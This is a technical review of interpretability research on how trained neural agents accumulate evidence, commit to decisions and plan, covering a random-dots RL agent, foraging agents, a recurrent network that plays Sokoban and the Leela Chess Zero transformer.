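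Aligning trials to the response gives better evidence. In an agent with an LSTM, activity climbed gradually before the response, whereas in an agent without one, the decision appeared only in the single step before it, as extrema detection predicts. The two agents behave alike, so only their internal activity distinguishes them.

Some LSTM units also seemed to reach a threshold at the time of the response, and this threshold seemed to fall as the trial went on. Such a collapsing bound would make sense because the agent meets easy and hard trials in random order. If it is still undecided after many steps, the trial is probably a hard one, and waiting longer will add little. However, this pattern was described from averaged traces, and the paper doesn't fit competing bounds to them.

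Averaging could partly explain the ramps. Aligning trials at the response would preserve a jump that always came just before the answer, and it did preserve one in the agent without an LSTM. But jumps at varying times before the answer would still average out to a ramp, and the paper doesn't report the variance and correlation tests that would settle this. These tests would be unusually easy to run because the trained network has no internal noise and always takes its most probable action, so any difference between two trials of the same kind comes from the dots. A researcher could compute the motion in every frame and check directly whether the LSTM state follows the running sum of that motion.

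In a second control, nine agents trained only on perfectly clear motion. When tested on noisy dots, they did not exceed 80.3% accuracy on average. A single sample of clear motion is enough to decide, so these agents gained nothing by waiting for more during training. They had also never seen noisy dots, so some of their errors may come from misreading the motion. Researchers can't raise a monkey without recurrent connections or in a world without noise, but they can train agents under either condition and see whether the animal-like pattern still appears. In this task, the pattern required both recurrent connections and training on noisy motion.

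Wispinski's thesis includes an experiment that the later paper leaves out. He raised or lowered the activity of single units in one agent for as long as the dots were moving. Raising the activity of a convolutional unit that preferred rightward motion had roughly the same effect as adding rightward motion to the stimulus. Changing the activity of an LSTM unit was more like giving one answer a head start. The agent chose that side more often and faster, and the other side less often and more slowly. Electrical stimulation of MT and LIP in monkeys produces a similar contrast, though the match is qualitative and comes from a few example units. The experiment shows that these units influence the choice, but not that they retain information, because the change in activity lasted throughout the motion. A brief change early in the trial would be more informative, because its effect should last until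 the choice in an accumulator and disappear in an agent that waits for one strong sample.

### Changes of mind and the missing test of commitment

To follow single decisions, Wispinski and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the agent's choice from LSTM activity at the moment of response. They then applied the decoder to every earlier step, which gave a decision variable that was positive for right and negative for left.

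They counted a change of mind only if the variable had moved at least 10 units from its starting level towards the option that the agent later rejected, and had stayed there for four steps. The starting level was 2.2, so before a left choice the variable had to reach 12.2. Read as log odds, 12.2 means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favour of an answer that the agent then didn't give. The scale is clearly not calibrated before the response, and the decoded value shows which side is ahead much better than it shows how sure the agent is.

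As in monkeys, changes of mind were more common on hard trials, and more of them went from wrong to right than the reverse. Evidence accumulation predicts more corrections than new errors because the evidence favours the correct answer on average, so it tends to reverse an early lean towards the wrong one. If a change of mind is defined as getting halfway to one bound and then ending at the other, a drift-diffusion model with v = s = a = 1 produces a corrective change on 22% of trials and a harmful one on 3%.

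But extrema detection also predicts more corrective than harmful changes of mind. For the agent described earlier, which waits for a sample beyond 2 or −2, we can count a change of mind whenever a sample between 1 and 2 in size points to one side and the final answer is the other. Corrective changes then occur in 19% of trials and harmful ones in about 1%, even though the agent has no memory and so cannot change its mind. The four-step rule offers some protection, because each video frame lasts three steps in the agent used for decoding, so one misleading frame is too short to count. Running the decoder on the agents without an LSTM would have been a stronger check.

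In another version of the task, the agents answered by moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target, and they sometimes changed direction on the way. Thirteen people doing a similar task did the same. These changes of mind are visible in the movement, so detecting them doesn't require a decoder. The excess of corrective changes was clear in the people but only just significant in the ten agents (p = 0.048, one-sided test).

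None of this tests commitment. In the eye-movement version, the dots vanish as soon as the agent answers, so no evidence arrives after the decision. The ramps and apparent threshold show how the agent might decide when to answer, but not whether there is a point before the answer when new evidence stops mattering. The arm agents show that starting to move is not commitment, since the agent can still turn back. The study doesn't test when the agent can no longer turn back, for example by feeding opposite motion to copies of the network's state.

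### What a known accumulator looks like

Accumulation can look quite different from a ramp, which is the expected signature because LIP neurons ramp. Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and Tiganj (2024), in *Incorporating a cognitive model for evidence accumulation into deep reinforcement learning agents*, built an accumulator into an agent, so its internal workings are known in advance. In a task designed for mice, the agent moves down a virtual corridor past 1 to 15 towers on each side, and at the end must turn to the side that had more. The evidence, n, is the difference between the two counts.

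The accumulator has two layers. The activity of each neuron in the first is

F = exp(−sn)

where s is a fixed rate that differs between neurons. F changes only when n changes, however long the agent spends in the corridor. The second layer combines these neurons using fixed weights, so that each of its units responds as

sᵏ⁺¹ nᵏ exp(−sn) / k!

A unit's activity is largest when n = k/s. Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues set k to 8, so a unit with s = 2 responds most when one side leads by four towers. Its activity falls to 21% of the maximum at a lead of two and to 9% at a lead of eight. As the evidence grows, activity passes from one unit to the next, as it does in the hippocampus of mice doing this task.

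Most units in the second layer rise and then fall, so a researcher who looked for units that climb towards a threshold would find few there and might wrongly conclude that this agent doesn't accumulate evidence. A decoder that reads the whole layer could still recover n. Agents with an LSTM, or with the similar but simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit), learned the task about as fast, but their units' activity mostly grew or decayed with the evidence and showed no sign of the hippocampal pattern. So two networks can solve the same accumulation task equally well while resembling different parts of the brain.

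Agents with only the first layer failed to learn the task in 12 million steps. The second layer is a fixed linear transformation of the first, so it adds no information. These agents therefore had the running total available, but in a form that training could not use.

### The same task, trained differently

If the mechanism varies between networks on one task, findings from the dots agent may not hold even for closely related agents. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, tested for such variation by training recurrent networks of the same design in two ways. One group learned from reward, and the other learned by supervised learning, in which the network is shown the right answer each time. In the task, two noisy streams of evidence arrive together, and a cue indicates which one the network should judge. The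 network responds after a delay.

Supervised and reward-trained networks can both reach high accuracy. Kononov and colleagues kept the stimulus on for a long time to see where the networks' activity would settle. The supervised networks nearly always settled into a constant pattern, while the reward-trained ones often settled into a lasting oscillation, especially when the evidence was weak. How often this happened also depended on how widely the initial weights were spread, which is unrelated to the task.

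In the reward-trained networks, two *fixed points* represented the final choice. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that the network returns to after a small disturbance. During the trial, the network's state moved over a surface that represented the evidence, and at the decision stage it settled at one of the fixed points. This is a plausible mechanism for commitment, because later evidence would have no lasting effect if it were too weak to push the state outside the region from which it returns to that point. Kononov and colleagues mapped these dynamics but didn't present contrary evidence after the state had settled, so it is unknown how firm the commitment is.

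Activity that looks like accumulation may not even require recurrence. In *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a training objective modelled on evidence accumulation produced a similar gradual time course in a policy network with no recurrence or explicit memory. A gradual shift towards one action is therefore poor evidence that the policy network stores a running total. For an agent trained on a different kind of task, such as writing code, results from the dots task are at most a reason to run the same tests.

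### Leaving a depleted patch

Foraging is closer to what agents do outside the laboratory, because the agent decides when to stop one activity and start another. An animal feeding in a patch gets less and less food as the patch runs down, and should eventually travel to a fresh one. According to the marginal value theorem, from behavioural ecology, the best time to leave is when the rate of reward in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

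Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, put LSTM agents in a simulated 3D world with two patches. The reward in a patch shrinks by about 1% per step, and entering one patch refills the other. If T is the number of steps in the patch and t the number spent travelling, the theorem gives

exp(0.01T) − 1 = 0.01(T + t)

An agent should stay longer in a patch when the journey to the next one is longer. The best time to leave is after 86 steps for a journey of 50 steps, and after 115 steps for a journey of 100. The trained agents did stay longer when the patches were further apart.

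The agents stayed in each patch an average of 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. Most of this came from discounting, which lowers the value of a new patch because the agent has to travel to reach it. Once Wispinski and colleagues accounted for each agent's discount rate, the average error was 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero.

To look for accumulation, they sorted one agent's patch visits into four groups by length. In some LSTM units, activity rose more steeply on visits that ended early, as it does in neurons in monkeys' cingulate cortex during a foraging task. When the patches were further apart, the slope did not change significantly, but activity changed more between entering and leaving, as if the threshold were further away. In monkeys, both the slope and the distance to the threshold change.

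Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove accumulation. The agent has little need to accumulate evidence, since the colour of the patch always shows the current reward and it could simply leave at a certain shade. Following the colour can't explain why the slopes differ between early and late departures, because the patch darkens the same way on every visit. But leaving takes several steps of movement, and an agent about to leave early may already be in a different place, or facing a different way, from one that will stay longer. A unit that tracks position could then show the same difference in slope, and the analysis doesn't rule this out.

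Good leaving times can also come about in other ways. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) compared DreamerV2 with two agents that learn directly from reward. DreamerV2 also learns to predict how its environment will change, and its leaving times came closer to those the theorem predicts. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to its ability to anticipate. DreamerV2 uses its imagined futures during training and doesn't search through them when it acts, so it may have learned when to leave without deliberating over its options at the time.

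### Decoding where a forager will go

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning in ForageWorld, a much richer task. The arena is 96 by 96 squares and is different every time, and the agent sees a 9-by-11 window of it. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. It has a recurrent layer of 512 units and no separate model of the world.

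After exploring an arena, the agents returned to patches they had already found, often by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had met fewer predators, seen more prey and eaten less often. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained decoders to predict an agent's past and future positions from its current hidden state. The decoders did better than chance for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, which the researchers take as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

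The prediction of future positions may have a simpler explanation. If a hidden state contains the agent's position and direction of travel, a decoder can predict where the agent will be later even if the agent has no plan. The baseline was the average distance that agents cover in that time, which doesn't account for direction. A stricter test would use moments when two agents are in the same place and moving the same way but later go to different patches, and check whether a decoder can predict from the hidden state which patch each will choose.

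The decoding also depended on an extra training objective. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the network both to earn reward and to report its position relative to where it started. Without the second objective, decoding fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. So the map-like code is useful to the agents, but learning from reward alone did not produce it.

The analysis assumes that the agent chooses a patch 50 steps before it eats, whatever happens on that trip. The researchers also did not change a hidden state to see whether the agent would head for a different patch, a test that others have run on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

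## Plans inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices.

The whole Sokoban level is visible from the start, so an agent's only reason to wait is to work out what to do. Like chess, the game therefore calls for deliberation without accumulating outside evidence.

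### The network and its thinking steps

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of this research studies. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A *kernel* is the small block of weights that links one channel to another.

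DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. An observation therefore passes through nine layers of computation before the network acts, and the hidden state carries over to the next step. The network learns only from reward. Researchers call this kind of agent *model-free* because it contains no simulator of the game and no built-in search procedure.

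Guez and colleagues used behaviour alone to test whether such an agent could plan. A planner should cope with new levels, learn from fairly few examples and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the standard test levels. To test its use of time, they forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. Researchers now call these *thinking steps*. Thinking steps raised the solve rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, each of which a weaker network had failed ten times. They did not improve the solve rate of a plain LSTM without the board-shaped layout.

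The picture of the level contains no noise, so the extra time can't have helped by averaging noise out, as it does for an accumulator given a noisy display of dots. But the result doesn't show that the network uses the time to compare plans. Information travels across the board mainly one square per layer, so a few more steps might only let the effect of a distant wall reach the agent's square.

### Decoding a plan square by square

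Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan in the hidden state of a DRC(3,3) that they had trained themselves. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is one of up, down, left, right or never.

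The simplest of these probes reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds at one square. It did far better than a probe that read the raw picture at the same square, and adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped. Each part of the plan is therefore stored at the square it concerns. The comparison with the raw picture rules out easy cues, such as a target on the square, but not everything else that might correlate with the agent's future moves, so the case for a plan depends more on interventions.

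When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several in the same tick. In one level, the first route led a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. Routes formed even in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent, so nothing could push the boxes.

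Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, in each of 1,000 levels. On average, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks passed. Averaging could hide sudden jumps in individual levels. Routes do grow piece by piece in the example levels, but Bush and colleagues designed those to be easy to read, so they may not be typical.

### Steering the plan

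To test whether changing the agent's plan would change its behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

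The two routes were paths for the agent to walk in one set of levels and to push a box along in the other. Each set contained 200 levels, which the researchers made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
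| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls had higher success rates than one would like. For the agent's route, the standard deviation between repeats was more than 30 percentage points, so some random disturbances must have worked quite well. The cleanest result is for box routes in layer 3. The experiment shows that the plan guides the agent, but because Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" part of the intervention at every step of the level, it doesn't show whether a rewritten plan would last without further intervention.

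Another set of levels links the plan to thinking time. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can't finish the level. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps at length 10 and three at length 14. During those steps, the decoded path grew backward from the far end, and when it reached the mouth of the corridor, the planned first push changed.

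Bush and colleagues then tried to replace the thinking time with an intervention. They took 200 levels of this kind that the agent always failed without thinking steps, and wrote in a single arrow pointing into the corridor. At the right layer and strength, this let the agent solve levels it had otherwise failed. The backward-growing path would have added the same arrow a few ticks later, so this is better evidence than the solve rate alone that thinking steps help by extending a plan.

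However, an agent is easy to steer on handmade levels with two clear routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test with their own DRC(3,3) on difficult levels from the standard collection. Their box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then changed the hidden state so that the probe's prediction at a box's square changed to a different direction. The agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average.

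Some interventions failed because the agent avoided pushes that would have trapped the box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the success rate to a best-case 82.5%. Interventions on the agent's own direction of movement succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% in the best case.

This is the reverse of the handmade levels, where the agent's route was easier to change than a box's. The difference is probably because the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out. Bush and colleagues' walking levels tested only moments when the agent wasn't pushing a box, while the harder test also included moments when it was.

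### How the network builds a path

A probe can give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues instead inspected all 96 of the network's channels without probes. They could interpret most of them directly. For example, in a channel for "right", a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They call such channels *path channels* and counted 59 of them, some for boxes, some for the agent and some that combine several directions. The other 37 either hold information such as the positions of targets and the agent's next move, or have no recognisable meaning.

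Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead. This lets the network store two pushes from the same square in different directions, one for now and one for later. After the agent makes the earlier push, the later one moves into the short-term channel.

To check the labels, the researchers erased what certain channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their values from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not explain most of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

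Writing new directions into the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Doing the same in the four channels that pass the next action to the output worked in 99.7% of cases. But controlling those four channels reveals little about planning because they are so close to the output.

Since the plan sits in separate channels, the weights between them can be read almost as rules:

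1. Weights from the picture place positive values beside boxes and targets, which start the paths.
2. Kernels extend each path. If "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right and a backward kernel at the square to the left. Weaker kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, so that a path can turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles place negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels spread these values too, and so erase a path from its blocked end.
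4. Where short-term channels for different directions are active at the same square, they inhibit one another until only the strongest remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues trace an example of this process in a level of 20 by 20 squares. One path grows forward from the box while another grows backward from the target. The backward path reaches a junction, where it can go straight up or turn left. If it goes up, the box would later move down through those squares, so this option activates the "down" channel. Turning left activates the "right" channel for the same reason. The straight kernels are stronger than the turning ones, so "down" suppresses "right" and the path continues upward.

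The path soon reaches a wall, turns, and reaches a second wall, where the "right" channel becomes strongly negative. The forward kernel carries the negative value back along the path, square by square, until activity in the "down" channel at the junction weakens. The suppressed alternative can then become active. A new path grows from the junction and meets the one coming from the box, which completes the route.

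The researchers tested this account by forcing the negative value at the second wall to be positive. The network then no longer erased the path and produced a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned square had suddenly lost more than half its activity beside a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where competition between directions also removes paths.

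Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition. The explanation doesn't yet cover what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change which plan the network follows.

### Rival paths and competing accumulators

Neuroscientists often model a choice between two options as two accumulators that inhibit each other, and the competition between paths looks much the same. The resemblance is easiest to see in a simplified version. Let R and D be the activity of the "right" and "down" channels at a box's square. Suppose that each strengthens itself at rate s and weakens the other at rate c:

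dR = (sR − cD) dt

dD = (sD − cR) dt

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an equation for the difference, x = R − D:

dx = (s + c) x dt

This equation is Bogacz and colleagues' imperfect accumulator with a positive λ, equal to s + c, and no drift v or noise. A small early lead therefore grows by itself until the limits on the channels' activity stop it. The real network has many more connections and isn't linear, so the equation gives only the direction of the effect.

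Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of growth in a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. After the first tick, both routes were visible and had similar activity. By the following step, the stronger route had begun to inhibit the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two channels, both routes stayed active, so the inhibition makes the choice. The stronger route led because the network's weights make "down" strengthen itself more than "right" does. In drift-diffusion terms this is a bias, since no evidence favoured either route.

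The comparison's main weakness is the lack of drift, since no stream of samples pushes x either way. Instead, the choice between two routes can depend on how soon each connects a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by planting two unfinished paths in the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left to complete, the longer path won because it arrived with higher activity. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the shorter path won.

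So the competition is a race to finish building a route. Short routes usually win because they take fewer updates to build, and the network doesn't seem to need a separate calculation of length. An accumulator in the dots task also races towards a finish, but its progress measures how strongly the evidence supports an answer, rather than how much of a route has been built.

When its self-reinforcement is too weak, the network can also lose its plan, as a leaky accumulator loses old evidence. On boards much larger than those in training, activity fades as a path gets longer, and the plan doesn't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. With a larger factor, an early mistake could become permanent because negative values no longer erased the wrong path.

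### Can a plan still change?

Winning the competition could count as commitment if nothing later reversed it, but several small experiments suggest that the network's plans often remain open to change.

In one level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) saw the agent switch plans after it had started moving. It took three steps to the right, walked back to its starting point and went left instead. When they wrote one of the paths into the hidden state at the first step, the agent followed it without turning back.

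Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they stop enforcing a poor plan, the network usually abandons it. In a nearly empty level, they steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps. As soon as they stopped, the network formed a shorter route and the agent followed it. The plans may be less changeable than this suggests, because the intervention altered the hidden state only at the current square of the box or agent. The rest of the hidden state still contained parts of the old plan, from which the network could rebuild it.

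Bush and colleagues changed the level itself during play, which is closer to giving an animal new evidence after it has made up its mind. In five example levels, they added a wall across a planned route, and the plan moved to another route every time. In five others, they removed a wall to open a better route, and the plan changed in three of them. They conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives.

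If that is right, the commitment is limited: the network may keep an established route when a better one opens, but it gives the route up when it becomes impossible. Inhibition between channels could produce the same pattern without anything marking the plan as complete, because a new route has to build up against a strong existing one, whereas a new wall weakens the existing route directly. Timing may also matter, since the walls in the two failures disappeared after the second and third steps, and those in the three successes after the first or second. Ten examples are too few to settle this. Finding out whether there is a point after which a better route no longer wins would require making the same wall change at every tick, in many levels.

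Some pushes in the game commit the agent more firmly, because they can't be undone. Once the agent has pushed a box into a corner, no revision of the plan can get it out. In practice, the plan needs to be good enough before the first irreversible push.

### Pacing as a stopping rule

Without extra thinking steps, the network often pushes boxes too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps on medium-difficulty levels, which raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. It solved 6.87% of the levels only with the thinking steps and 2.23% only without them, so the extra steps sometimes hurt. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. On the levels the agent solved only with the six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the same work, describes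 the network as greedy by default.

At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and argue that training encourages it because the extra steps give the network more time to improve its plan before an irreversible move.

Their evidence comes from 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels and from further comparisons on hard ones. Most cycles begin within the first five steps, and giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminates about 75% of these early cycles. The researchers also made the agent stand still just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same course as it had without the interruption for 30 steps or more. Cycles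 therefore seem to help the agent mostly by giving it time, and where it walks during them seems to matter little.

They also retrained the network with an extra action for standing still. When standing still carried a smaller penalty than moving, agents replaced much of their pacing with standing still, and the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Some cycles remained, and these may be accidents.

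The result most suggestive of deliberation is that plans improved 60% faster during cycles on hard levels, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The score for how well the decoded plan matched later box moves rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points at comparable times outside them. However, plans at the start of a cycle scored only 51.1 out of 100, against 68.1 elsewhere, so they had more room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the improvement was about 2.0% per step in cycles and 1.9% outside them. The network may be refining its plan at its usual rate, with the agent pacing when the plan has the most room to improve.

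That would still be useful, and it would make pacing look like an adaptive stopping rule, where the agent delays acting until its plan is good enough. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that the benefit of forced thinking steps appears early in training and gradually fades on easier levels. One explanation is that the network gets better at judging when to take extra time without being forced to.

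If the network has a true stopping rule, its plans should reach about the same quality at the end of every cycle, regardless of the level's difficulty or the cycle's length, just as LIP neurons reach a common firing level before an eye movement. The published comparisons cover the quality of plans when cycles begin and how fast they improve, but not whether they reach a common quality by the end. A probe for whether the agent was currently pacing did poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network seems to have no clear internal signal that it is still deliberating.

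The network may not need to monitor the quality of its plan. Judging from the path channels, the agent could pace only because no finished path yet leads it to a box, and stop when one does. The completed path would then act as the bound. This would also explain the greedy mistakes, since a path to the nearest box can be complete while the plan for the whole level is not. A direct test would be to write a complete path into the channels at the start of a cycle and see whether the agent stops pacing at once.

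### Is it search?

The researchers disagree about what to call this. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. They conclude that DRC(3,3) does so, using an algorithm that resembles bidirectional search, which searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet.

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues uses a stricter definition of search, which requires generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They found no sign that it represents several plans at once or assigns a value to each plan. A probe that read the whole board could recover the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but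 probably by counting the squares the agent would visit. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

The weight analysis overturned part of that conclusion, because rival routes do exist side by side until one suppresses the other. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go further, treating a path's strength as a kind of value. Targets add positive activity to a path, obstacles add negative activity, and the stronger path wins. They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that uses its own optimisation process to pursue a goal.

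The planted paths are a problem for this reading. Every step costs reward, so a route of 7 squares is worth more than one of 13, yet the longer route won when both were equally close to completion. Taufeeque and colleagues accept this and describe the network's values as slightly different from the ones it was trained on. A simpler interpretation is that path strength reflects whether a route is feasible and connected, and that nothing in the network estimates how good the outcome would be. On that view, the network generates rival plans, rejects impossible ones and selects a winner, but doesn't rank workable plans by their results. That falls short of the strict definition of search, but it is still deliberation because the network compares and revises plans before the agent acts.

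This kind of plan doesn't depend on recurrence, whereas the gradual build-up of activity in the dots task does. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, a network without recurrence that must recompute its plan at every step. Its plans were about as easy to decode as those of DRC(3,3), with an F1 score of 84.5%, although it solved fewer of the harder levels. The plan improved from layer to layer within a single pass, and extra steps in the game didn't improve it further. Any look-ahead in a chess network that chooses its move in one pass would also have to form across layers.

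## Look-ahead and overridden solutions in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built around a neural network. In normal play, a search program runs the network many times before each move. The network is still strong without search, when it chooses each move in a single pass.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token. In each layer's attention step, 24 units called *heads* pass information between squares. In the feed-forward step, the layer transforms each square's hidden state separately. After the last layer, an output stage called the *policy head* scores each move using the hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, then turns the scores into probabilities.

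With a single pass per move, the network's only internal time is depth, so any look-ahead has to form across these layers.

### Future moves within one pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such moves in about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first and third moves belong to the player solving the puzzle and the second is the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

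For each puzzle, the researchers made a copy of the board with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that altered the full network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference between the two boards would involve more than simple rules of thumb. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing the hidden state of one square at one layer with the corresponding state from the changed board.

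At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The network's choice of first move therefore depends unusually strongly on a square that matters two moves later.

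Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between those two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe that started from the first move's landing square identified the third move's with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the higher accuracy depended on something the trained network had learned.

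These experiments followed one line of play in puzzles that the network gets right. They are good evidence of look-ahead, but they don't show whether the network compares one line with another.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes found the seventh move's landing square with low accuracy, but did better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece the player had moved on the third, and the player's fifth move was to a new square. It almost disappeared when the fifth move captured a piece the opponent had just moved.

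The heads are also specialised, with L12H12 mattering more in lines that end in checkmate and L12H17 in lines that don't. This looks more like several routines for familiar patterns than one general procedure for calculating moves. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This resembles the rival routes in the Sokoban network, but it is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. The result shows that both lines affect the choice, but not that the network weighs them against each other.

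### Reading a move preference at every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tracked the network's choice of move from layer to layer. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which passes a middle layer's hidden states through the network's output stage. To read layer 8, for example, they set the output of every later attention and feed-forward step to zero, and the policy head converted what remained into move probabilities. This is a little like making a language model answer partway through its reasoning.

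Each layer's preferences can then be used to play chess. In a tournament between the layers, strength rose in three phases. The Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) went from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, rose slowly to 1,082 by layer 10, and then climbed steeply to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output.

Improvement with depth might suggest that the network gradually accumulates support for its final choice. Suppose that every layer added an equal, independent amount of evidence to a running score for each move. By the accumulator formula, scores halfway through would have a correlation of √(1/2) = 0.71 with the final scores. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For normally distributed scores with this correlation, it would be

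τ = (2/π) arcsin(0.71) = 0.5

The probabilities should also sharpen. If a move gained 0.5 in log odds over its only rival at each layer, its probability would rise from 62% after one layer to 99% after ten.

Sandmann and colleagues found neither pattern in 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The ranking of moves after the early layers was, if anything, slightly opposed to the final ranking. Agreement with it stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the moves, stayed roughly constant on average. The network therefore seems to re-rank the moves instead of gradually raising the probability of an early top-ranked move.

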